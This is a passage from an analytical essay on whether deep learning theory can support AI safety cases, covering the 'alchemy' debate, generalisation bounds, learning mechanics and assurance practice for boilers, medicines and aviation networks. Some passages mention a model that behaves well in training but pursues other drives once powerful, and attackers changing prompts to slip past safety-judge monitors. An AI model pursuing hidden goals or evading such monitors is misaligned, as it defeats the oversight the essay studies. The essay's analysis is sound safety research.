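LeCun posted a retort at about the time of the article, though probably not to Sutskever. He found it funny that people who credit theory with magical properties dismiss engineering and empirical science as alchemy. VentureBeat could not establish whom he meant, but he may have been answering its new interview with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning. In that interview, *Today’s AI is not science, it’s alchemy*, Gilbert used the word more literally than most. He said that the people building AI believe they are doing something magical, and that they work in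 secret, as alchemists did, without peer review or accountability.

Gilbert replied to LeCun that engineers can dam a stream or a river because theory captures the basic dynamics, whatever the dam's size. He also claimed that this kind of engineering had always rested on natural science. LeCun's steam engines are a counterexample to that claim, but the claim is a fair account of how engineers work now. Theory lets an engineer vouch for a dam larger than any she has built. This matters for AI because developers regularly release models larger than any they have tested before.

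### From alchemy to a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the most drastic conclusion from the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines the reasoning. Developers grow a model much as a gardener grows a plant, without needing to know how it works inside. They can reward friendly behaviour, but they cannot choose the drives that produce it. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. A model that behaves well in training might likewise pursue something quite different once it had more power.

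Yudkowsky had already argued for another premise in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure with a superhuman AI, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. He added that the field would have to close at once if it were held to the standards of an ordinary road bridge. He and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, that AI companies have shown no safety plan with enough technical rigour to survive questioning. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a long global ban on advanced AI development.

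That conclusion depends mostly on the claim that the first failure would be fatal. Alchemists ruined many experiments and some of them poisoned themselves, but others could carry on and learn. Without that claim, a lack of understanding supports something closer to Rahimi's position, that people should keep poorly understood systems out of uses where mistakes do serious harm. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They run an AI company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world, so they have an interest in the matter, but their demand for evidence is reasonable.

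### Three kinds of rigour

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind draws a distinction that helps separate some of these complaints. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge that others can reproduce, predict from and explain, and operational rigour means making systems perform reliably in practice. He thinks deep learning has advanced mainly through operational rigour. Developers measure performance on a test, keep what improves the score and repeat, which they can do without knowing why anything works.

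He also asks why people call deep learning alchemy but not medicine, which is also full of gaps. He answers that a doctor can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the organ, but a researcher often cannot tell whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, the training data or how training proceeded. The quantities inside a network also seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise.

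Nguyen argues that reliable operation builds on understanding in most engineering, but has to take its place in AI. A high test score can then mislead. He cites a study of image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise grass. He expects operational rigour to carry the field a long way towards more capable systems, but not to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment includes what a system must never do, and he thinks people have to understand a system well enough to anticipate when it might do those things.

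### Is AI safety itself a science?

Critics have also made the charge against AI safety research. The title of a 2023 essay, *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, implies that the charge was once fair but is becoming less so. A more common form of the charge is that worries about AI catastrophe "aren't scientific". In *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, Masley (2026) replies that this can mean either that nobody can test the claims now or that the claims break a basic rule of science, as a perpetual motion machine would.

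Masley accepts that the first meaning of the charge applies to the claim that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and says that it applies equally to military forecasts and the theory of nuclear deterrence. He denies that the second meaning applies, because the claim assumes only that minds are physical. He complains that critics establish the first meaning and then dismiss the field as if they had established the second.

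He also thinks that people expect too much of single experiments. If an object changes speed when no known force is acting on it, a physicist will suspect an unknown force before doubting Newton. Astronomers reasoned this way when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, but it did not exist, and physicists eventually had to replace Newton's theory.

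This is a good defence of a warning, which can deserve attention before anyone can test it. But a developer who writes a safety case is vouching for a system, and needs claims that somebody can check. Physicists can reasonably be patient with a theory that has just failed a test, but a developer whose model fails a safety test can nearly always find some fault with the test, so an assessor should ask in advance which results would count against the claim.

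### Four complaints

People have made four complaints by comparing AI to alchemy or calling it unscientific. The complaint about understanding is still current. The Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman repeated it in an essay for a general audience, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026).

| Complaint | Who has made it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | Dreyfus | A machine that reaches the goal |
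| The methods are unexplained | Rahimi and Recht, Shalev-Shwartz, Tsimerman | An explanation that makes correct predictions |
| The research practice is careless | Lipton and Steinhardt, Pineau, Gilbert on secrecy | Better experiments, open to outside checks |
| The results cannot be assured | Rahimi on health care, Yudkowsky and Soares, Nguyen on alignment | Sound grounds for trusting a particular system in a particular use |

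The charge that AI's goal is impossible has little bearing on safety cases, which are about systems that exist. But developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of some harm, and Dreyfus's example should make them careful. He inferred what digital computers could never do from a general view of how they work, but a claim that a model cannot do something needs evidence from that model.

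Careless research damages the evidence in a safety case, but people can correct it without any new theory. Nguyen uses a helpful distinction between getting similar numbers when someone else reruns an experiment and reaching the same conclusion when the conditions change. A safety case usually needs the conclusion to hold when conditions change, because a system is never used in quite the conditions it was tested in. Secrecy makes both kinds of result harder to check.

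An unexplained method weakens an argument only if the argument depends on the missing explanation. A developer can count a finished model's mistakes without knowing why batch normalisation speeds up training. The developer needs an explanation only to apply that result to inputs unlike those tested, as with the nerve-agent refusals.

A safety case must directly answer the complaint that the results cannot be assured. Rahimi moved to this complaint from the one about unexplained methods in a few words about health care, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so over a whole book, but a method being unexplained does not by itself mean that its results cannot be assured. A photo-captioning service can tolerate one mistake in a hundred, and anyone can measure a rate like that without a theory. If a use requires a far lower error rate, the complaint holds unless tests can measure a rate that low or a theory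 can provide the assurance that tests cannot.

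## How much can deep learning theory explain and predict today?

The founders of learning theory wanted a guarantee of how well a trained model would do on data it had never seen. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalisation bound as an upper limit on a model's true error that holds with high probability. It has the form

true error ≤ error on the training data + gap

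The true error is the model's average error over all the inputs it might receive, provided they come from the same source as the training data. The phrase "with high probability" accounts for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative. The hard part is finding a formula for the gap between training error and true error.

There is a gap because training picks one model out of many after seeing the data, and with enough models to choose from, some will fit by luck. For M possible models and n training examples, a standard result is that, with 95 per cent probability,

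gap ≤ √[(ln M + 3) / 2n]

A network with p parameters of b bits each has 2^(pb) possible settings, so ln M is about 0.7 × p × b. Ignoring constants, the gap then grows like √(p/n). For 100 parameters and a million examples, √(p/n) is 0.01, which is a useful guarantee. When there are more parameters than examples, it is more than 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is then true of every model, good or bad, and theorists call it vacuous. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training pictures, √(p/n) is about 5.7, yet networks of that size recognise most new pictures correctly.

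### Random labels

Theorists could still hope that networks were less flexible than their parameter counts suggested. Zhang, Bengio, Recht and colleagues (2016) tested this idea with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports training the same networks, with the same settings, on a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and no rule connected the pictures with the labels. With the true labels, a network of 1,649,402 parameters classified 100 per cent of the training pictures correctly and 85.75 per cent of new ones. With random labels it again reached 100 per cent on the training pictures, but only 9.78 per cent on new ones, about what guessing would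 achieve. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On a harder set of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Networks also learned labels for pictures made of random noise.

The networks could evidently memorise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labelling of n examples with only 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values describing each example. For the 50,000 pictures, that is about 103,000 weights, and their network had sixteen times as many.

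The two runs used the same network, pictures and training procedure, and differed only in the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. Any limit on this gap calculated only from what the runs had in common must be the same for both. It must therefore be at least 90 points, which is too high to explain the gap of 14. This rules out the parameter count as an explanation, along with more refined measures of flexibility such as Rademacher complexity, which is defined by how well a set of models can fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same argument in reverse. If training could reach only simple functions, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels.

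Developers also use aids to generalisation, such as shrinking the weights a little at every step. The main experiment ran without these, and switching them on raised test accuracy only from about 86 to 89 per cent. Gradient descent itself may help by finding small weights, but this can be only a minor part of the explanation. In a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and small weights might mean a simple function. But when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed pictures of handwritten digits in a way that halved the test error, the overall size of the weights rose from 220 to 390.

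### Bounds for language models

The random-label argument does not apply to a formula that depends on the particular model that training produced. If someone can write that model down in L bits, the bound above still holds when 0.7 × L replaces ln M, so a model with a short description gets a small gap. A network may be easy to compress if it has found a real pattern, but not if it has memorised 50,000 random labels. Most recent bounds for language models use this idea, and researchers get the short description by rounding the weights or by training very few of them.

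A generalization bound proved for a compressed model covers only the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a well-known bound for the language model LLaMA 2 applies to a version with its weights rounded to two bits, and may not hold for the original.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds a language model's average loss on the next token, or word-piece, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e², or roughly seven, equally likely tokens. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of about 11 nats, so any bound above that is vacuous. In the paper's worked example, a model has one parameter for every twenty training tokens and stores each parameter in three bits. The formula then limits the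 gap between training loss and true loss to about 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, the true loss is at most about 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens.

That bound is a real guarantee for a very large network, but it covers only the model's average loss at predicting next tokens drawn afresh from natural language, each following a stretch of text from the training data. It applies to a rounded version of the model with a little random guessing mixed in. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover whole new sequences or the quality of what the model writes.

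*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) has since given much shorter descriptions. A student model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a teacher model, trained on real data, picks among them. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record the picks. For language models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, the description comes to about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds are the best so far for models with billions of parameters, and they get tighter as models grow. They apply to the student, which approximates the teacher.

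Bazinet and colleagues found a way to bound the error of an unmodified model. They bound the error of a simpler stand-in, then add a limit on how often the two models disagree, which they can measure on unlabelled data. The largest model they tried was GPT-2, from 2019, which they used to classify product reviews. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) instead proves a bound by assuming that text follows a particular statistical model, so the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

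Bounds now also exist for models after further training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a four-billion-parameter model that had learned from automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming and two other areas. They guaranteed a minimum average accuracy on new questions of the same kind, within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. They warn that the guarantee does not hold for other kinds of questions, and that nobody has shown that one is achievable for the much larger models in general use.

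*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) comes closest to a safety claim. A judge is a model that reads another model's answers and classifies each as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues adapted existing judges to new data by training only a few numbers. The smallest adjustment to a judge with eight billion parameters takes 80 bits to store. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simple formula would limit the gap between the judge's error rate on those examples and on new data from the same source to about 5 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula.

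These bounds limit the average error rate of the judge that screens the monitored model's answers, over prompts and answers like those in the sample. A bound holds only while the monitored model, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same. A developer could use it in a safety case, because these conditions are explicit and an assessor can tell when they no longer hold. But suppose one answer in a million explains how to make a nerve agent. The judge could pass every one of those answers, and its error rate would rise by only one in a million. The sample may include attacks, but people who learn what the judge blocks will ask for something else, which changes the mix of prompts, so the bound no longer applies.

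An ordinary test on held-out data is an easier way to get a limit of this kind, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) concede in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that it would be tighter than their own bound. If a developer keeps 50,000 examples out of training and tests one finished model on them, M is 1 and the gap is at most about half a percentage point, whatever is inside the network. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal defend their bound as an explanation, because it links generalisation to how few internal features the model uses. Lamb and colleagues add a practical reason for using such bounds, since labelled safety data may be too scarce to hold any back.

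### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, April 2026) argues that a different sort of theory is emerging. The paper calls it learning mechanics because it describes how a network's weights move during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. The theory is meant to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. The evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly, the limit of infinite network size, simple empirical laws, the study of training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

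**A network one can solve.** Linear networks, such as the one in Rahimi's toy example, are now among the best understood. The smallest has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the correct output is s times the input, so that training has to bring the product a = w₁w₂ up to s. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both learn slowly while they are small. If they start out equal and the steps are tiny, then

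rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

The product barely moves at first, then rises quickly, and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), where a₀ is its starting value. If a₀ is 0.001, that takes 1.04 units of time when s is 4 and 3.45 when s is 1. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network splits into independent parts that each follow this equation. The network therefore learns the strongest pattern in the data first. When the part with s = 4 is half learned, the part with s = 1 is less than 1 per cent learned, and a tester could easily conclude that the network could not learn it. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, though the exact formula no longer holds.

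A network's width is the number of units, or neurons, in each layer. Suppose a very wide network's output is the sum of contributions from n neurons, divided by √n. The contributions start out random and partly cancel, so the output has a moderate size. Training shifts them all in the same direction, so it can change the output by a useful amount even if each neuron shifts by only about 1/√n. That shift is about 1 per cent with 10,000 neurons, and it approaches zero as the number of neurons grows to infinity. In that limit the network still learns, but its internal features stay as they were at the start, and it behaves like one of the kernel machines of the 2000s. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

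If one divides by n instead, each neuron has to change substantially for the output to change at all. The network then develops new features that suit the data, which theorists call the rich regime. Chizat and colleagues showed the difference by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the 200 neurons gathered around the directions of the three. With a large multiplier they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. One scale factor can therefore change how the same network learns the same data, and one cannot tell from a low loss which kind of learning happened.

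Developers have to choose settings such as the step size before training, and trying many of them on a very large model takes too much computation. They can test settings on a small model, but the best step size there is usually wrong for a large one. A neuron in a network of width n adds up n weighted values. One training step changes all n weights in directions that suit the current input, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size, so the neuron's total changes by roughly n times the step size. To keep that change the same at every width, the step size for these weights must shrink in proportion to 1/n. A step size of 0.01 at width 256 becomes about 0.0003 at width 8,192.

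Yang and colleagues worked out the corresponding rules for the other parts of a network. In their experiments on language models, the best step size fell as width increased under the usual rules, but stayed almost constant under the new ones after allowing for the factor built into them. Developers can therefore tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. Gilbert had said that theory lets engineers dam a river as well as a stream, and this transfer is the nearest equivalent in deep learning. But it applies only to training settings, and does not predict how the large model will answer a request that the small one refused. Simon and colleagues also note that the theory describes networks in the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

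**The edge of stability.** Textbooks analyse gradient descent on a loss shaped like a bowl. If the bowl's curvature is λ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). With η = 0.02 and λ = 90, the multiplier is −0.8, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom each time. With λ = 110, the multiplier is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far from the bottom as it started. The boundary between converging and diverging is λ = 2/η, which is 100 in this example.

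Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that successful training runs typically reach that boundary, although one would expect them to stay well below it. They trained networks on the full data set at every step and measured the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. It rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the longer run. Damian and colleagues explained why training does not break down. Above the boundary, the weights swing more and more widely across the valley, but the curvature of a real loss varies from place to place, and wide swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to climb again. Later work turned this into equations that closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. Nobody has yet explained in a realistic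 network why the sharpness keeps rising.

This is the kind of knowledge Rahimi wanted in 2017. It began with a simple measurement, and it corrected the textbook.

The evidence that different models behave alike is less settled. Image generators with very different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal features of large models seem to grow more alike as the models improve. If models reliably converged like this, a safety finding about one would be some evidence about the next. But Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. They also list scaling laws, the fitted formulas for a model's average prediction error, among the simple laws that still lack an agreed explanation.

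### Objections to the project

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their project, including that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and failed. They reply that the most informative networks are recent, that experiments on them are fast and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They expect solutions to their ten main open problems within about a decade. Their reply is reasonable, but it gives an assessor nothing to use in the meantime.

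Another objection is that a language model is far too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues accept that this will take a long time, but point to local theories, such as the rules for step sizes, that are already useful without explaining a whole model. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, since networks mostly reflect what they learn from. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The random-label experiment supports their view, because the network and training procedure were the same in both runs, so the labels alone accounted for the different results.

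They also consider whether AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect people working with AI to make the breakthroughs, though this forecast could be wrong. Their other reply, which does not depend on the forecast, is that anyone who wants to oversee AI systems needs an explanation that people can follow, unless they are prepared to let the systems oversee themselves.

The most important objection for safety cases is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place furthest from learning mechanics. A claim that a model will refuse to help with a nerve agent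 falls under psychology in this comparison. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will one day provide rigorous foundations for safety work, but write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### Averages and rare behaviour

Proponents of learning mechanics say it mainly describes "coarse aggregate statistics", such as the average loss or the sharpness, and prefers accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. Safety claims, however, usually concern something rare. Suppose two models are identical except that one gives dangerous instructions in reply to one prompt in a million. Even if that model's loss on those prompts is 10 nats higher, its average loss is only 0.00001 nats higher. A theory could predict both models' average loss accurately and still not help tell them apart.

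Returning to classical worst-case bounds would not solve this, because "worst case" means something different there. A classical bound holds even for the worst possible source of data, but it limits only the average error over inputs from that source. In a safety case, the worst case is the single most harmful thing a system does on any input, and a rigorous classical bound can fail to limit that harm.

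The difficulty may not be permanent. Simon and colleagues compare their use of infinite limits to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Physicists can also calculate the distribution of molecular speeds, including the tiny fraction of molecules that move extremely fast, and chemists use that fraction to estimate reaction rates. So a statistical theory can cover rare events if it predicts a whole distribution and stays accurate at the extremes. Nobody has such a theory for how a language model's behaviour varies across prompts. Even with one, an assessor would have to allow for people who search for the rare prompts that make the model fail, which has no counterpart in a gas.

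## How have other fields assured things they could not explain?

LeCun replied to Rahimi in 2017 that people had built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He was right about invention, since Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712 and physicists did not settle the laws of thermodynamics until about 1850. But a safety case has to show that something is unlikely to hurt people, and the history of steam is much less reassuring about that.

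### Steam boilers

Newcomen's engines ran at about the pressure of the atmosphere, so a boiler that failed usually just leaked. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were smaller and more powerful but had boilers that could burst violently. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 deaths. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died. Histories of the American boiler code usually report at least 10,000 explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, and 1,300 to 1,400 a year by the end.

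By 1910 thermodynamics was sixty years old. There were far more boilers by then, so the counts do not show that each one had become more dangerous, but the theory LeCun mentioned had plainly not made them safe. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get out of heat. Whether a boiler bursts depends on the strength of its shell. In the wall of a thin cylinder,

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

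A boiler 1.2 metres across might have iron walls 10 mm thick and run at a pressure of 0.7 newtons per square millimetre, or about seven atmospheres. The stress in the wall is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, which is 0.7 × 600 / 10, or 42 newtons per square millimetre. Good iron plate broke at about 340, but the engineer William Fairbairn found by experiment that a seam with a single row of rivets had only 56 per cent of the plate's strength, so the seam would break at about 190. The boiler is therefore about four and a half times as strong as it needs to be, a ratio engineers call the factor of safety. If rust eats away half the wall, the factor falls to a little more than two. It has to cover everything the formula leaves out, such as flaws in the iron.

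Before engineers could rely on this reasoning, they had to discard some wrong explanations. One popular theory held that water splashing on red-hot plates produced hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such ideas with money from the US Treasury. Its committee rejected the hydrogen theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler violently. It also measured how iron and copper weaken with heat, and found a fault in a common safety device, a plug of soft alloy meant to melt before the boiler got too hot. The most easily melted part of the alloy oozed out first, leaving a plug that melted too late.

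Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamboats under pressure every year. On land, private bodies did most of this work. Mill owners around Manchester formed an inspection association in 1854, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection together with insurance in 1866. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a national code. Its first edition, dated 1914, required new boilers to have a factor of safety of five. Between 1992 and 2001, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 127 deaths, or about 13 a year.

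Inspection and codes were only part of the reason boiler safety improved. Steel replaced iron, newer designs held the water in many narrow tubes so that a single rupture released less energy, and electric motors replaced many small factory steam engines. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. But theory made a small and specific contribution, mainly through the stress formula and measurements of material strength.

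Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, compared boilers with computer programs in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994). She argued that high-pressure steam engines had spread faster than engineers' understanding of why boilers failed, and that software was repeating the pattern. Her comparison supports Rahimi more than LeCun. It also suggests that engineers can manage with modest theory if it tells them which quantity to control. Halving a boiler's pressure halves the stress on it, so an engineer who is unsure of the iron's strength can run the boiler further below its limit. A language model's developer who is unsure how reliably it refuses harmful requests has no comparable quantity to reduce.

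### Medicines with no known mechanism

Medicine better supports the view that measurement can replace explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the drug's label still describes its mechanism as unknown. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not to explain how it works.

The usual evidence for a drug is a randomised trial. Suppose researchers enrol 2,000 patients and use a computer to assign half at random to the drug and half to a dummy pill. Patients differ in age, diet, genes and much else that nobody has measured, but random assignment spreads these differences evenly between the groups on average. If 100 of the 1,000 patients on the dummy pill have a stroke and 70 of the 1,000 on the drug do, the gap is 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of less than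 about 2.4 points in 19 trials out of 20. The researchers can therefore attribute the difference to the drug with some confidence, even if they have no idea what it does in the body.

A trial can also correct a theory. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In 1991 Echt and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Doctors had understood part of the mechanism, and the wrong conclusion they drew from it killed patients. This is a good reason to be careful with a plausible but partial explanation in a safety case.

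A trial's result applies to people like those who took part. Thalidomide, which a German company sold from 1957 as a safe sedative, had not been properly tested in pregnancy, and some 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Regulators therefore approve a drug for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. They also monitor it after approval, because a trial of a few thousand people will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. Monitoring can be slow to reveal a harm. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it only in 2004, after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug.

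The developer of a frontier model can also run randomised trials, comparing what people do with and without access to the model. Monitoring is in some ways easier than in medicine, since a company that runs the model on its own computers can record every conversation. But the developer mostly lacks a defined population, because nearly anyone may use the model for nearly any task, and both the users and the tasks change from month to month. A trial also measures an average, which can hide rare but severe harm. And some users deliberately try to make the model fail, a problem that drug trials don't have to allow for.

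Drug approval also depends on more theory than the lithium example suggests. Chemists know exactly which molecule is in the tablet, and toxicologists know a good deal about how doses build up in the body. Patients outside the trial resemble those in it because they have the same organs and much of the same biochemistry, whereas requests to a language model have no comparable shared structure.

### London's argument and a reply

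Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He disagreed with the many people who had argued that doctors should not rely on a diagnostic program nobody can explain, because doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and have prescribed lithium for decades without anyone knowing how it works. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation can give false confidence. Patients will suffer if a rule that programs must be explainable leads hospitals to use less accurate ones. London wanted regulators to insist instead on careful evidence that a program is accurate and reliable at a particular task, and to discourage its use for anything else.

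Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a program's accuracy in tests is only part of what helps a patient. A doctor has to interpret the program's output, decide when to overrule it and explain the decision to the patient. A slightly less accurate program that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. Whether it would is an empirical question for each program, but London's argument does not rule it out.

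Work that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 provides a stronger case against London. Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model trained on the same records had learned a readable rule that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate only while that treatment continued, and hospitals acting on it would have sent these patients home instead. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

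A test on further hospital records would not have caught this mistake, because the same treatment would have shaped those records too. A randomised trial of the actual decision, to admit or send home, might have caught it. London's standard is therefore sound if the evidence comes from the use in question, but gathering such evidence can put patients at risk, whereas reading the rule did not. His argument gives little support to a general-purpose model, because nobody can name the particular task it will perform.

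### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators have had to deal directly with the lack of explanation. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean published a report on assurance for neural networks. Daedalean, a Swiss company, was developing such networks for aircraft and so had an interest in a workable route to approval. EASA called the report a first major step, based on certain assumptions and a single use case.

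Engineers often draw the development of aircraft systems as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped version that adds steps for preparing the data, training the network and checking the trained network on test data. Engineers then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because the conversion can invalidate a guarantee that held on the developer's machine. Once the system is flying, a monitor has to detect inputs unlike those in the prepared data, because the performance guarantees don't apply to them.

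A concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 set out what a company should show. One of its objectives, LM-04, is that the company should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". As one way to get them, the agency gives a classical formula for the gap between a network's errors in development and in operation:

gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of network could label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10,000, which is small for a modern network, a guarantee to within one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

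EASA concedes that the bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It remains open to sharper bounds, and meanwhile accepts a limit obtained by testing the finished network on a large, separate dataset. This matters because a regulator looked for a theoretical guarantee, found that it mostly could not get one, and relied on measurement instead. The measurement is only as good as the data, so the agency also asks for evidence that the data cover the system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A company might divide that domain into boxes by altitude, time of day and so on, and count the examples in each. EASA notes that this will not work for everything, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds in a photograph.

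The agency also paid Airbus Protect and two partners to test several generalisation bounds on speech recognition for air traffic control, pictures of aircraft damage and a collision-avoidance system. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) says that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures that theorists had expected to predict good generalisation were correlated with worse generalisation. The methods for checking whether data were complete all gave fuzzy answers that needed expert judgement. The researchers also asked what a target of 95 per cent accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. A damage detector could meet that target if it missed one small dent in twenty at random, but also if it missed every lightning strike of a certain shape.

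This work is now becoming regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal opened for consultation in November 2025, and the agency planned a second for 2026.

### How researchers verified ACAS Xu

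The collision-avoidance system in those experiments, ACAS Xu, is the best-known example of neural networks with proven properties. It advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

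Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to prove statements about such a network for every possible input in a range. Their method uses the fact that each unit in the network applies max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. A tiny example shows the idea. Suppose a network computes

output = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 3)

and the claim is that the output never exceeds 8 when x is between 0 and 5. If x is at most 3, the second term is zero and the output is 2x, which is at most 6. If x is more than 3, the output is 2x − (x − 3) = x + 3, which is at most 8. Two cases have covered infinitely many inputs, and no sampling was necessary.

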